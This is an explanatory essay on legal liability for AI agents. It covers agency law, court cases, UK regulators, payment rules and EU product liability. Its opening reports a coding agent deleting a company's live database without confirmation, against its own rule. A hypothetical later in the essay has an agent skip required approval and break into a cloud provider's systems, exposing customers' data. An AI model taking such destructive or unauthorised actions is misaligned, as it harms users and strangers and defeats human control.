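In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent, made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging (test) environment. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live data. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took about nine seconds, with no request for confirmation.

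Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that PocketOS lost three months of reservations and its new customer sign-ups, and was down for more than 30 hours. The company first used a three-month-old backup, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Crane then reached Railway's chief executive, whose team restored the missing data within 30 minutes. News reports disagree on whether this was on the Sunday or the Monday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. A Railway employee told Chandler that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the request.

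In the reply that Crane published, the agent quoted a written rule it already had against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, so the quoted words don't clearly cover deleting a volume at a hosting company. The reply, widely described as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. IMDA warns that a model's explanation may not accurately represent how it reached a decision.

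Railway's own account suggests better limits on an agent's access. The agent found an access token, a type of credential, on the user's machine. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that this token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS would have had to choose it, and Abdelwahab admits that the process didn't make the right choice obvious.

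Delaying the deletion would have helped even with the wrong token. Railway kept the data for 48 hours when somebody deleted a volume through its website, but a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour period now applies to both. If it had applied in April, PocketOS could have undone the deletion itself as soon as its software stopped working.

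This limit probably mattered most, because nobody had to predict what the agent would do or respond within nine seconds. It wouldn't help a company that discovers a missing archive after three days, and it can't recall data that an agent has sent to a stranger. Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. That would add protection only if the person read the message properly.

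The agent acted faster than a person could intervene, but nobody needed the volume deleted that day. A 48-hour delay would have barely affected PocketOS.

Chandler describes a similar case from March, in which an agent deleted the database behind an online course platform run by the developer Alexey Grigorev. His hosting provider restored the database within a day. Afterwards, Grigorev protected the data with measures that did not change the agent. He kept more backups in more places, tested daily that he could restore them and turned on protection against deletion.

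### Who may decide that waiting is too costly

An agent shouldn't decide for itself whether to wait or go ahead. If its goal is to catch discounts or finish a repair, waiting counts as failure, and it can treat almost any obstacle as a reason to go ahead. The best person to decide is someone who answers for the harm caused by both delays and mistakes. A sales manager who wants customers to get quick refunds, but whose budget doesn't pay for wrong ones, will tend to favour speed, while a security officer who is blamed only for fraud will tend to hold everything.

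That person can make the decision in advance. Suppose a food wholesaler uses an agent to watch over its cold stores at night. The operations manager writes this rule:

> If two sensors show more than 8 °C and none of the three people on the call list answers within ten minutes, call the listed repair firm. Spend no more than EUR 2,000, and report it to everyone on the list.

The sensors, not the agent, establish that there is an emergency, and the agent can't choose who gets paid. If both sensors are wrong, the wholesaler pays for an unnecessary visit. Without the rule, the wholesaler could lose a store full of food while the agent waited for an answer.

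An institution cannot write a rule in advance for every emergency. When something unforeseen happens and nobody answers, the agent should wait, even though waiting will sometimes cause greater losses than acting. The institution can reduce those losses by adding people to the call list. If the agent could declare its own emergencies, the limit on its authority would no longer apply in situations nobody had planned for.

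Higher stakes can change the right decision without changing who should make it. If the supplier in the payment case threatened to stop deliveries at midnight, an idle factory would cost the company EUR 30,000 before anyone could resolve the problem in the morning. Holding the payment would therefore cost EUR 30,000 if the new account is genuine. Paying a false account would lose EUR 48,000, and deliveries would still stop because the supplier would not have received its money. Paying has the lower expected cost if the chance of fraud is below about 38 per cent.

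The threat is a strong reason to wake the finance manager, but not to let the agent pay, because it may come from the fraudster. The manager can ask a colleague in purchasing whether the dispute is real and phone the supplier's director at home. She may also know that the factory has enough parts for a week, in which case the EUR 30,000 is not at risk.

### Deciding the payment case

Without such a threat, the agent should hold the EUR 48,000 payment. The discount justifies the risk of a misdirected transfer only if the chance of fraud is below 2 per cent, and the company has no good reason to believe the chance is that low. The company might recover some of the money from the bank or the thief, but it can't count on that tonight. Even if it expected to recover half, paying would be better only if the chance of fraud were below about 4 per cent.

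Sending a small test payment wouldn't help. One euro will arrive whether the new account belongs to the supplier or a thief, and nobody at the supplier is awake to confirm that it came. Paying into the old account is also risky, even though the supplier has received money there before. If the account is closed, the bank will probably return the payment. But if the supplier has sold the invoice to a finance company, the paying company could owe the money again. The agent also has no instruction to use the replaced account details.

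If the company has authorised the agent to write to suppliers, it can send a message before midnight to the address in the supplier's old contract, asking for one more day to take the discount. The message moves no money and doesn't mention the new account number, so it reveals little even if a fraudster reads it. A supplier that values the business may well agree. At eight, the finance manager finds the held payment at the top of her list, phones the supplier and releases the money if the details are right.

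In the worst case, the company loses EUR 960. Paying an employee EUR 50 a night to be on call every night would cost EUR 18,250 a year, about the same as losing 19 such discounts. Unless the employee can also deal with other problems, the company would do better to have the agent process discounted invoices the day before they fall due.

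## When an agent's act binds the institution

Suppose the accounts agent in the payment case asks the supplier for one more day to take the discount. At seven the next morning, the supplier's sales manager offers the extra day if the company confirms an order worth EUR 200,000 for the next quarter. The agent replies "Confirmed" before the finance manager arrives at eight. Nobody at the company wanted the order. Whether the company must take the goods depends on *attribution*, the legal rule that treats an agent's act as the act of a person or company.

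An agent's act can be attributed to a company that was not at fault. Suppose the software vendor changed the agent overnight without telling anyone, and the previous version would have referred the supplier's condition to a person. The company was not careless and could not have prevented the reply, but the order may still bind it. The supplier had even less control over the agent, and one of them has to bear the loss. The company's lack of fault matters mainly when it tries to recover its loss from the vendor.

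A company can also be careless without being bound by a contract. If it never tested how its agent answers suppliers, it was careless. But if the supplier's sales manager knew that the agent had no power to order goods, there is probably no contract.

### What the other side may reasonably believe

An agent's express and implied authority depend on what the company wants, while its *apparent authority* depends on what the company has led others to believe. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, sets two conditions. The other party must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal (here, the company) said or did. An agent therefore can't create apparent authority by itself. If the accounts agent writes "I am authorised to place orders", the company must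 also have given the supplier some reason to believe it.

The supplier might argue that the company gave the agent an address at its own domain, told suppliers to write there, and accepted a small order that the agent confirmed in the spring. The company might answer that the agent signs as "Accounts payable", that every other order came from the purchasing department, and that this order is ten times the usual size. The company seems to have the better argument, though accepting a few more orders like the one in the spring would weaken it.

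The rule protects the supplier because the supplier can't see the company's internal limits. If those limits alone decided whether an order was binding, suppliers would need proof of authority before accepting any order, and a company could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones. The company can also easily correct a false impression. A line under each message, such as "This system answers questions about invoices and cannot place orders", would make the supplier's belief unreasonable. The same words on a web page the supplier has never opened probably wouldn't have that effect.

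It is less clear how much it matters that the supplier knows it is dealing with software. Most people know that language models make mistakes, so a supplier should have some doubt about a surprising confirmation. But the company chose to let the software answer its mail, and suppliers could hardly do business with the company if they had to doubt every reply.

A company can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. If the finance manager reads the exchange and tells the supplier to go ahead, the order binds the company as if she had authorised it beforehand. Her conduct may ratify the order even if she sends no message. She generally can't keep the extra day for the discount and reject the order that the supplier asked for in return, because ratification applies to the whole transaction.

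Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, which is a problem when several agents work together. Suppose a warehouse agent books in the goods and the accounts agent pays for them, but nobody reads the exchange. The company has behaved as if it accepted the order, although no person considered it. A court might infer the company's knowledge from its records, or just make it pay for whatever goods it used.

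*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a business owner whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further errors. Whether this was ratification or just good customer relations, it avoided a dispute about authority. Honouring an agent's mistakes is sensible when they are small, but few companies could do so for an unwanted order of EUR 200,000.

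### Whether the law of agency fits software

Lawyers disagree about whether these rules should apply to software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) quotes the Restatement's definition of agency as a relationship between two persons, in which both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. Software can't consent or owe a duty. A comment in the Restatement accordingly treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. On that view, the reply "Confirmed" is a message from the company.

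Kolt instead uses agency law to identify what can go wrong. He combines it with the economic theory of *principal-agent problems*, the difficulties that arise when one party delegates work to another. An agent may have information that its user lacks about what it is doing, have wide discretion, serve somebody else's interests or delegate work to others. His example is a user who tells an agent to make USD 1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with USD 100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are prohibited or when the agent should ask for consent. Kolt also argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

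Desai and Riedl treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look to computer science for ways to meet them. They reject applying that law directly to software. Human agents mostly respond to rewards and penalties, but the interfaces through which software sends requests can block those requests, much as the payment software blocks a transfer above its cap. They find no good counterpart in computer science to an agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include these duties when they train models.

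These two articles therefore support using agency law to identify problems more than to supply rules for courts. The lawyers who advised IMDA discussed agency only briefly and gave priority to contract and *tort*, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

In an ordinary sale, it often makes no difference whether the agent counts as the company's representative or its tool. If a shop's agent sells a printer at the advertised price, the shop has to deliver it either way. The distinction can matter when the agent does something strange. If the agent is a representative, the company can argue that the agent had no authority and that the other party should have realised this. If the agent is a tool, there is no separate authority to dispute, so the company would have to show that the agent's message was a mistake and that the law lets the company withdraw.

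The answer also affects who else can be sued. A human agent who claims powers she doesn't have may owe the supplier compensation, and one who takes a bribe from the supplier is liable to her employer. Software has no money, so any such duty would have to fall on a person or company. Legislators could create one without settling the older dispute. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) examines a US discussion draft from June 2026 that would impose fiduciary duties, roughly duties of loyalty and care, by statute. Such a duty would matter if a vendor took commission from one supplier and the vendor's agent then steered a customer's orders to that supplier.

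### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about an institution's responsibility for its software concerned a wrong answer from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page stating that the airline didn't grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

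In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything there. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt CAD 650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

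The tribunal awarded the money for *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving false information to someone entitled to rely on it. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the case combined attribution with fault. The tribunal didn't decide whether the chatbot had apparent authority to change the airline's fare rules, or whether a company is liable for a wrong answer after taking every reasonable precaution. Because Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked, the tribunal also didn't consider whether a language model should be treated differently. Its decisions don't bind other courts.

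An institution can't safely assume it escapes responsibility because software gave the answer. But Moffatt's claim that he reasonably relied on the chatbot was unusually easy to believe, because a discount after a family death is plausible and the chatbot was on the airline's own site. If it had promised him free flights for life, he would have had a much harder time showing that his reliance was reasonable.

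### Quoine v. B2C2

When programs make a contract with each other, it can be hard to say who made a mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on the cryptocurrency trades mentioned earlier. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that normally set its prices from market data on Quoine's exchange. Its programmer had added an emergency price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, to use when there was too little data. That was about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin.

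When the price feed failed in April 2017, Quoine's software wrongly classed some customers who had borrowed to trade as no longer able to cover their debts, and it automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was available. The only offers to sell that it found were B2C2's. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms made completed orders irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

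Quoine's main defence was that the trades were void because one side had made a mistake that the other side knew about. Both traders were programs, and a program doesn't know or believe anything in the legal sense. The judges disagreed about what to examine instead.

- **The majority** looked at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He had chosen the emergency price to protect B2C2 and hadn't foreseen these events, so the trades stood.
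- **Jonathan Mance**, who dissented, asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have allowed the reversal.

The majority's approach makes trading predictable, because nobody can cancel a completed sale merely by showing that the price was absurd. Mance's approach avoids giving one party an enormous gain from a technical fault. His test also works better when nobody wrote the particular offer. The majority could examine one man's reasons for choosing the number 10 because the programs were *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The judges didn't decide how to treat a program that can respond to the same input in different ways.

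Suppose the language model that negotiates for the supplier offers the company a EUR 4,800 machine for EUR 48, and the company's agent accepts within a second. The developer of the company's model did not know about the machine, and the employee who set up the agent told it only to buy at the lowest price. Under a strict version of the majority's test, a court would look at what these two people knew about the mistake. Neither knew of it, so the company might keep the machine at that price. The court could instead ask what a sensible buyer would have thought of the price.

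### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can also act on a website whose owner may object. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can shop for its user. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises Amazon's complaint that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon also says the assistant's requests resembled ordinary browsing and continued after several demands to stop, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

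Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Harvard's JOLT Digest explains that the judge distinguished the customer's consent from Amazon's and concluded that Perplexity lost its right to enter once Amazon withdrew permission. The ban never took effect because Perplexity appealed and obtained a stay.

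On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, set the ban aside. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because "the CFAA contemplates access by a person" and the person who used Amazon's computers was the customer.

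That conclusion depended partly on how the assistant works. According to the judges' description, quoted by the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the customer tells the assistant what to find, and it sends screenshots from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The judges reasoned that the assistant couldn't operate wholly independently, since it needed both her direction and those instructions. Perplexity's servers chose the individual steps, which could support the opposite conclusion, but the customer chose the task, and everything passed through her own browser and account.

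The decision left most of the larger questions open. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court didn't decide whether a developer can be liable in tort for what its agent does, or whether a developer with more control over an agent might itself be "accessing" a website. It also didn't decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation, so it remains uncertain whether a website owner can exclude an agent that its customer has invited. The ruling concerned only the preliminary injunction, and the case has gone back to the district court (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

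The court's reasoning may reassure deployers less than developers. If an accounts clerk sends a browser agent into a supplier's website, the court's approach points to the clerk, and perhaps through her the company, as the one who entered. That doesn't make the entry unlawful, since she may have had the right to log in. But it suggests that a company can't expect the developer to answer for every visit just because the developer's servers determined where to click.

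### Statutes on contracts made by machines

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did or of the terms they reached. A person can also form a contract with a program. The company therefore couldn't escape the EUR 200,000 order merely by showing that everybody was asleep. Whether this exchange amounted to a contract depends on other law.

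Section 10 lets people cancel some transactions made in error. Suppose a man buying chairs from a shop's agent types 100 instead of 10, and the agent gives him no chance to correct the number. He can cancel the order if he promptly tells the shop, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods and hasn't benefited from them. The shop's terms can't remove this right.

The rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program, so it wouldn't help the company with its own agent's error. It is unclear whether the rule protects the man if his personal agent enters the wrong number, because the wording covers an error "made by the individual" and he typed nothing wrong. If the two sides had agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors, another part of section 10 could help whichever side followed the procedure. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake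 applies.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), published by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), has legal force only where a country adopts it. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed on a different method of attribution. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

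Both conditions matter. If the supplier's agent offers the EUR 4,800 machine for EUR 48, the supplier can argue that it couldn't have expected such a price and that any buyer would have realised this. If the agent offers it for EUR 4,300, the supplier may be just as surprised, but the buyer has no reason to think it's anything but an ordinary discount. The sale would stand, and the supplier would lose EUR 500. The exception resembles Mance's test more than the majority's, because it depends on what the other party should have noticed.

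A supplier whose agent often makes absurd offers would have a weaker case for cancelling a sale, because it could reasonably have expected such an offer. This gives the supplier a reason to repair or restrict the agent instead of cancelling the sales it dislikes.

### What UK regulators expect

Regulators have taken a simpler approach than the courts because they can enforce a firm's duties without deciding whether its agent made a contract. On 9 March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026) explains that consumer law applies to an agent's conduct as it does to a person's, and that companies can be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking it. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention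 to agentic AI* adds that the CMA expects people to review an agent's work regularly, including its prices, refunds and handling of complaints, and to correct problems quickly.

This differs from attribution in contract. If a shop's agent advertises a false discount, the CMA may fine the shop, but the fine doesn't entitle any customer to the discount. For that, the customer needs a contract or another legal claim. The shop can therefore end up paying both a fine and a customer's claim for the same mistake, or a fine even when no customer has lost anything.

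The CMA and the three other regulators in the DRCF later issued a joint statement on personal agents, which shop or deal with businesses for their users. *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reported on 2 November that the regulators hold organisations responsible for the agents they deploy. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists what the regulators want businesses to work out: how consumers give an agent permission, how they will know when it is acting for them, who is responsible when something goes wrong, and how they can put it right. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already said in an October release that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

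The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) followed with its own statement on 24 November, shortly after Meta announced the UK launch of Muse, a personal agent that can make purchases and chase refunds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when a third party supplies the agent. The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities would follow.

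The FCA left that last question to the firms. Refusing every such payment would be safest for a bank, but customers could get around the refusal by giving an agent their ordinary login, and the bank would then know even less about who was paying. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the regulator plans further work with industry on agents' identity and delegated authority. Consumers have little certainty in the meantime. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reports that the FCA advised them to find out what protections they have, if any.

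### When the customer authorised the agent but not the payment

Payment law usually separates payments that a customer authorised from those she didn't. The bank generally has to refund her if a thief steals her card and buys a coat, but not if she buys the coat herself and regrets it. Purchases by an AI agent are hard to classify, because she may have authorised the agent without authorising what it bought.

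Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy a winter coat for up to GBP 150, and it buys one for GBP 900. The UK's *Payment Services Regulations 2017* treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with her bank. She can argue that she never consented to GBP 900. The bank can reply that she agreed to let the agent approve payments with its digital key, and that the agent did so here. If the bank never received the GBP 150 limit, it could not have enforced it.

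The following answers are inferences from the wording of the regulations, because they don't mention AI agents.

| What happened | Did she authorise the payment? |
|---|---|
| She saw the final price and approved it | Yes |
| The agent bought an ugly coat for GBP 140 | Probably. She left the choice to the agent |
| The agent exceeded a limit that the bank had agreed to apply | Probably not |
| The agent exceeded a limit that only the agent had received | Unclear, though the bank has a good argument that she did |
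| A thief copied the agent's key and used it | No, although she may bear some or all of the loss if she was grossly careless with it |

Fraud makes the problem worse. UK banks must reimburse many consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a payment themselves. If a fake shop tricks a customer's agent instead, that rule may not apply, because nobody deceived her personally. She may not be able to recover the money as an unauthorised payment either, because nobody stole her credentials. A court could treat deceiving the agent as deceiving her, which seems the fairer reading, but she can't be sure it will when she hands over the task.

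US consumers face a similar difficulty. *Regulation E*, which governs electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, gives them little protection when their agents overspend. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" initiates without actual authority. If the agent isn't a person, the transfer looks like the consumer's own. Even if the agent counts as a person, the definition generally excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the means of access, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

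In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their complaint about an "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and about dispute procedures that leave out some of the parties. Banks would benefit from sharing these losses with shops and AI companies, but the complaint is fair. A card dispute normally involves the customer, the shop and their banks, but not the agent's vendor, which may have caused the purchase of the GBP 900 coat.

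Companies generally get less protection than consumers. In the United States, Article 4A of the *Uniform Commercial Code* governs most large business transfers. A payment order counts as the company's own if the company authorised it or if the law of agency binds the company to it, so a case could depend on the disputed question of whether agency law applies to software. Often the bank won't need to rely on agency law. If it agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure with the company and followed it in good faith, it can usually treat the order as the company's even if nobody authorised it.

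Suppose the accounts agent had sent the EUR 48,000 to the false account under rules like these. If the bank followed the agreed procedure, the company, rather than the bank, would probably bear the loss. The company would normally still owe the supplier EUR 48,000, because paying a stranger doesn't settle a debt. But if the company and its bank had agreed beforehand that a person must confirm every new account number, a transfer sent at 23:40 without that confirmation would have broken the procedure, and the company would have a strong claim to get its money back.

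## Harm to others: negligence, defective products and strict liability

In the payment case, the supplier can still sue on its unpaid invoice if the money goes to a thief. But an agent can also harm people who have no contract with the company. Suppose the accounts agent attaches the wrong file to an email and sends a stranger the home addresses and bank details of 300 people who work for a supplier. If a thief uses those details, the 300 people need a claim in tort, and for most such claims they have to prove that somebody was careless.

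### The parts of a negligence claim

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care towards somebody to whom one owes a duty of care. Its elements are much the same in all common-law countries, whose law grew out of the decisions of English courts:

1. *Duty.* The defendant owed this claimant a duty to take care.
2. *Breach.* The defendant did less than a reasonable person in its position would have done.
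3. *Causation.* That failure caused the claimant's loss.
4. *Remoteness.* The loss is of a type that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.

The claimant also has to prove how much she lost.

The lawyers who advised IMDA applied these elements to a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent that a company sells to the general public. In its terms, the company warns that the agent may take unexpected actions and assigns responsibility for them to users. Alice keeps her phone number and card details in a document stored with a cloud provider, and she lets the agent read the document. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

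Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class, which opens for booking at midnight. The cloud provider is down for maintenance, so the agent can't read the document. In its written reasoning, the agent treats the next step as needing Alice's approval, but notes that she is asleep and the class may soon be full. It breaks into the cloud provider's systems, which causes more downtime and exposes other customers' documents. Thieves use some of the data to steal those customers' identities.

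The cloud provider and its customers may struggle to show that anyone owed them a duty. Some damage to others was foreseeable, but Singapore's courts also require a sufficiently close relationship between the two sides. The company that sold the agent has never dealt with these customers, and it could object that a duty to them could amount to a duty to the whole world. The number of possible victims can't be a complete answer, because drivers owe a duty to every other road user. The company also sells its agent for use at scale and has more control over it than the victims do. A better objection is that the victims here have mostly lost money, while a careless driver usually injures people or damages their cars. Courts in many common-law countries are slower to recognise a duty when the loss is financial.

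Causation is difficult to establish because the break-in may have resulted from the model's training, the agent's design, Alice's instructions or some combination. The agent's written reasoning could help Alice. If it is accurate, the agent had identified the need to ask but went ahead anyway, so clearer instructions would probably have made no difference. But a court would need other evidence, because such explanations can be inaccurate.

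### What reasonable care could require

IMDA starts from what each party can control. The following table applies that approach to Alice's case.

| Party | What it could reasonably do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and tell customers where these safeguards fail | How far it must anticipate the uses of a general-purpose model |
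| System provider | Test whether the agent obeys approval rules, add controls if it doesn't, and give users a way to supervise it | How much testing is enough for an agent that can use any website |
| User | Tell the agent to ask before high-impact steps | Whether she must also watch it work |
| Cloud provider | Maintain industry-standard security | Whether it must prepare for agents that it never invited |

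The firm that supplied the browser tool is harder to blame, because the tool correctly carried out the actions the agent chose. The firm might still have a duty to block websites already known to be harmful.

For a product sold to the public, IMDA suggests judging users by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. Alice seems to meet that standard. If she had to watch the agent at midnight, she would gain little by having it book the class for her. A company that uses an agent in its business should have to do more, because it chooses the tasks and permissions and can pay somebody to test them.

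If the cloud provider's security was poor, a court could find it partly to blame for its own loss (*contributory negligence*) and reduce its compensation. Its customers might also have a claim against it for failing to protect their documents.

The warning in the company's terms may affect what the company owes Alice, but the cloud provider's other customers never agreed to those terms. The warning also gave Alice too little information to act on. If it had said that the agent sometimes skipped approval in tests when the user didn't answer, she would have had a reason not to leave it running overnight.

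Courts have no fixed formula for reasonable care, but the American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. This resembles the earlier calculation for payment checks, except that it must include losses to strangers. Suppose one booking in a million leads to a break-in that costs other people EUR 500,000, an expected loss of EUR 0.50 per booking. A safeguard that prevents 80 per cent of break-ins would reduce that loss by EUR 0.40, so a company should use it if it costs EUR 0.20 per booking. But if the victims can't recover their losses, the company saves EUR 0.20 per booking by leaving the safeguard out.

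### Whether the law leaves a gap

IMDA's lawyers considered the possibility that everyone in Alice's case had acted reasonably and the break-in still happened. One could argue that in such cases the loss stays with the victim. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the victim can't sue it. Everyone who built or used it took reasonable care, so nobody was negligent. Nobody could have foreseen the harm, so it is too remote anyway.

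The agent's lack of legal personality matters least, because claimants can sue the companies behind it. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), from a discussion in Washington: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Making the agent a legal person wouldn't help victims unless somebody also gave it money or insurance.

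The claim that everyone took reasonable care is harder to accept. The company chose to sell an agent that could use a browser unattended at midnight. If its only safeguard was an instruction to ask for approval, and software could have enforced that rule, a court might well find the company careless. But reasonable care doesn't eliminate accidents. Suppose the company tests 100,000 bookings and finds no break-ins. By the calculation used for the payment record, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a million bookings a year would cause about 30 break-ins.

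A type of harm can be foreseeable even if the way it came about was not, and the claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm often confuses the two. IMDA cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a British case in which workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a boy knocked one in. Nobody would have expected the explosion that followed, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, so the boy could recover damages.

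In IMDA's example, a company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will cause financial loss, perhaps through bad trades. Whether harm is foreseeable therefore depends heavily on how it is described. "Financial loss" covers nearly everything a trading agent might do wrong. "Loss from breaking into another firm's systems" is much narrower, and a court might think it unforeseeable for an agent that books classes. IMDA accepts that there can be a fine line between the type of harm and the way it happens.

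Some of IMDA's lawyers thought that developers, providers and users had accepted the risk of surprises because everyone knows that agents behave unpredictably. This argument is too broad, because if knowing that something might go wrong were enough, no harm would ever be too remote for liability. The argument is stronger when it relies on specific behaviour that is already public. For example, after the incidents of 2026, a developer can hardly claim that it never imagined an agent entering another company's computers without permission.

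When everyone was careful and the type of harm was new, the victim still bears the loss. Tort law has the same result outside AI. If a tree that looked healthy falls on a parked car, the tree's owner normally pays nothing. Treating AI agents differently needs a further reason, such as that a company earns money by exposing strangers to a risk they never accepted.

Most victims are likely to have trouble paying for proof. If a stranger loses EUR 4,000 to an identity thief, and an expert charges EUR 30,000 to examine the agent's design and the model's training, she won't sue, however strong her case. IMDA's lawyers disagreed about whether this problem was worse than in other technical disputes. Their suggestions included cheaper and faster procedures for consumers, duties to keep records, and *presumptions*, which let a court treat a fact as true unless the other side disproves it.

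### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Union has adopted some of these ideas in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). A claimant has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous law, unless somebody changes one so substantially that it counts as new.

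Each member state must pass its own law to apply the Directive. Germany published its Act on 27 October 2026, six weeks before that date. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), parliament changed only one provision of the government's draft.

#### Which products, and who pays

Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether a customer installs it on a device or uses it through the cloud. Mondaq's *Neues Produkthaftungssystem* explains that the German draft exempts open-source software only outside commercial activity. Offering software in exchange for personal data is commercial, so an agent isn't exempt just because users pay nothing for it.

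The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component if it agreed to the component's use in the product. In Alice's case, the company that sold the agent would be the manufacturer. The developer of the language model could presumably be liable as the maker of a component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims may also be able to claim from importers, suppliers and some online marketplaces.

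A company that only uses an agent is not its manufacturer, but it can become one by substantially modifying the product. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on the company's own data could have that effect. A company that wants its accounts agent retrained on its old invoices should first find out whether this would make it liable as a manufacturer.

#### When an agent is defective

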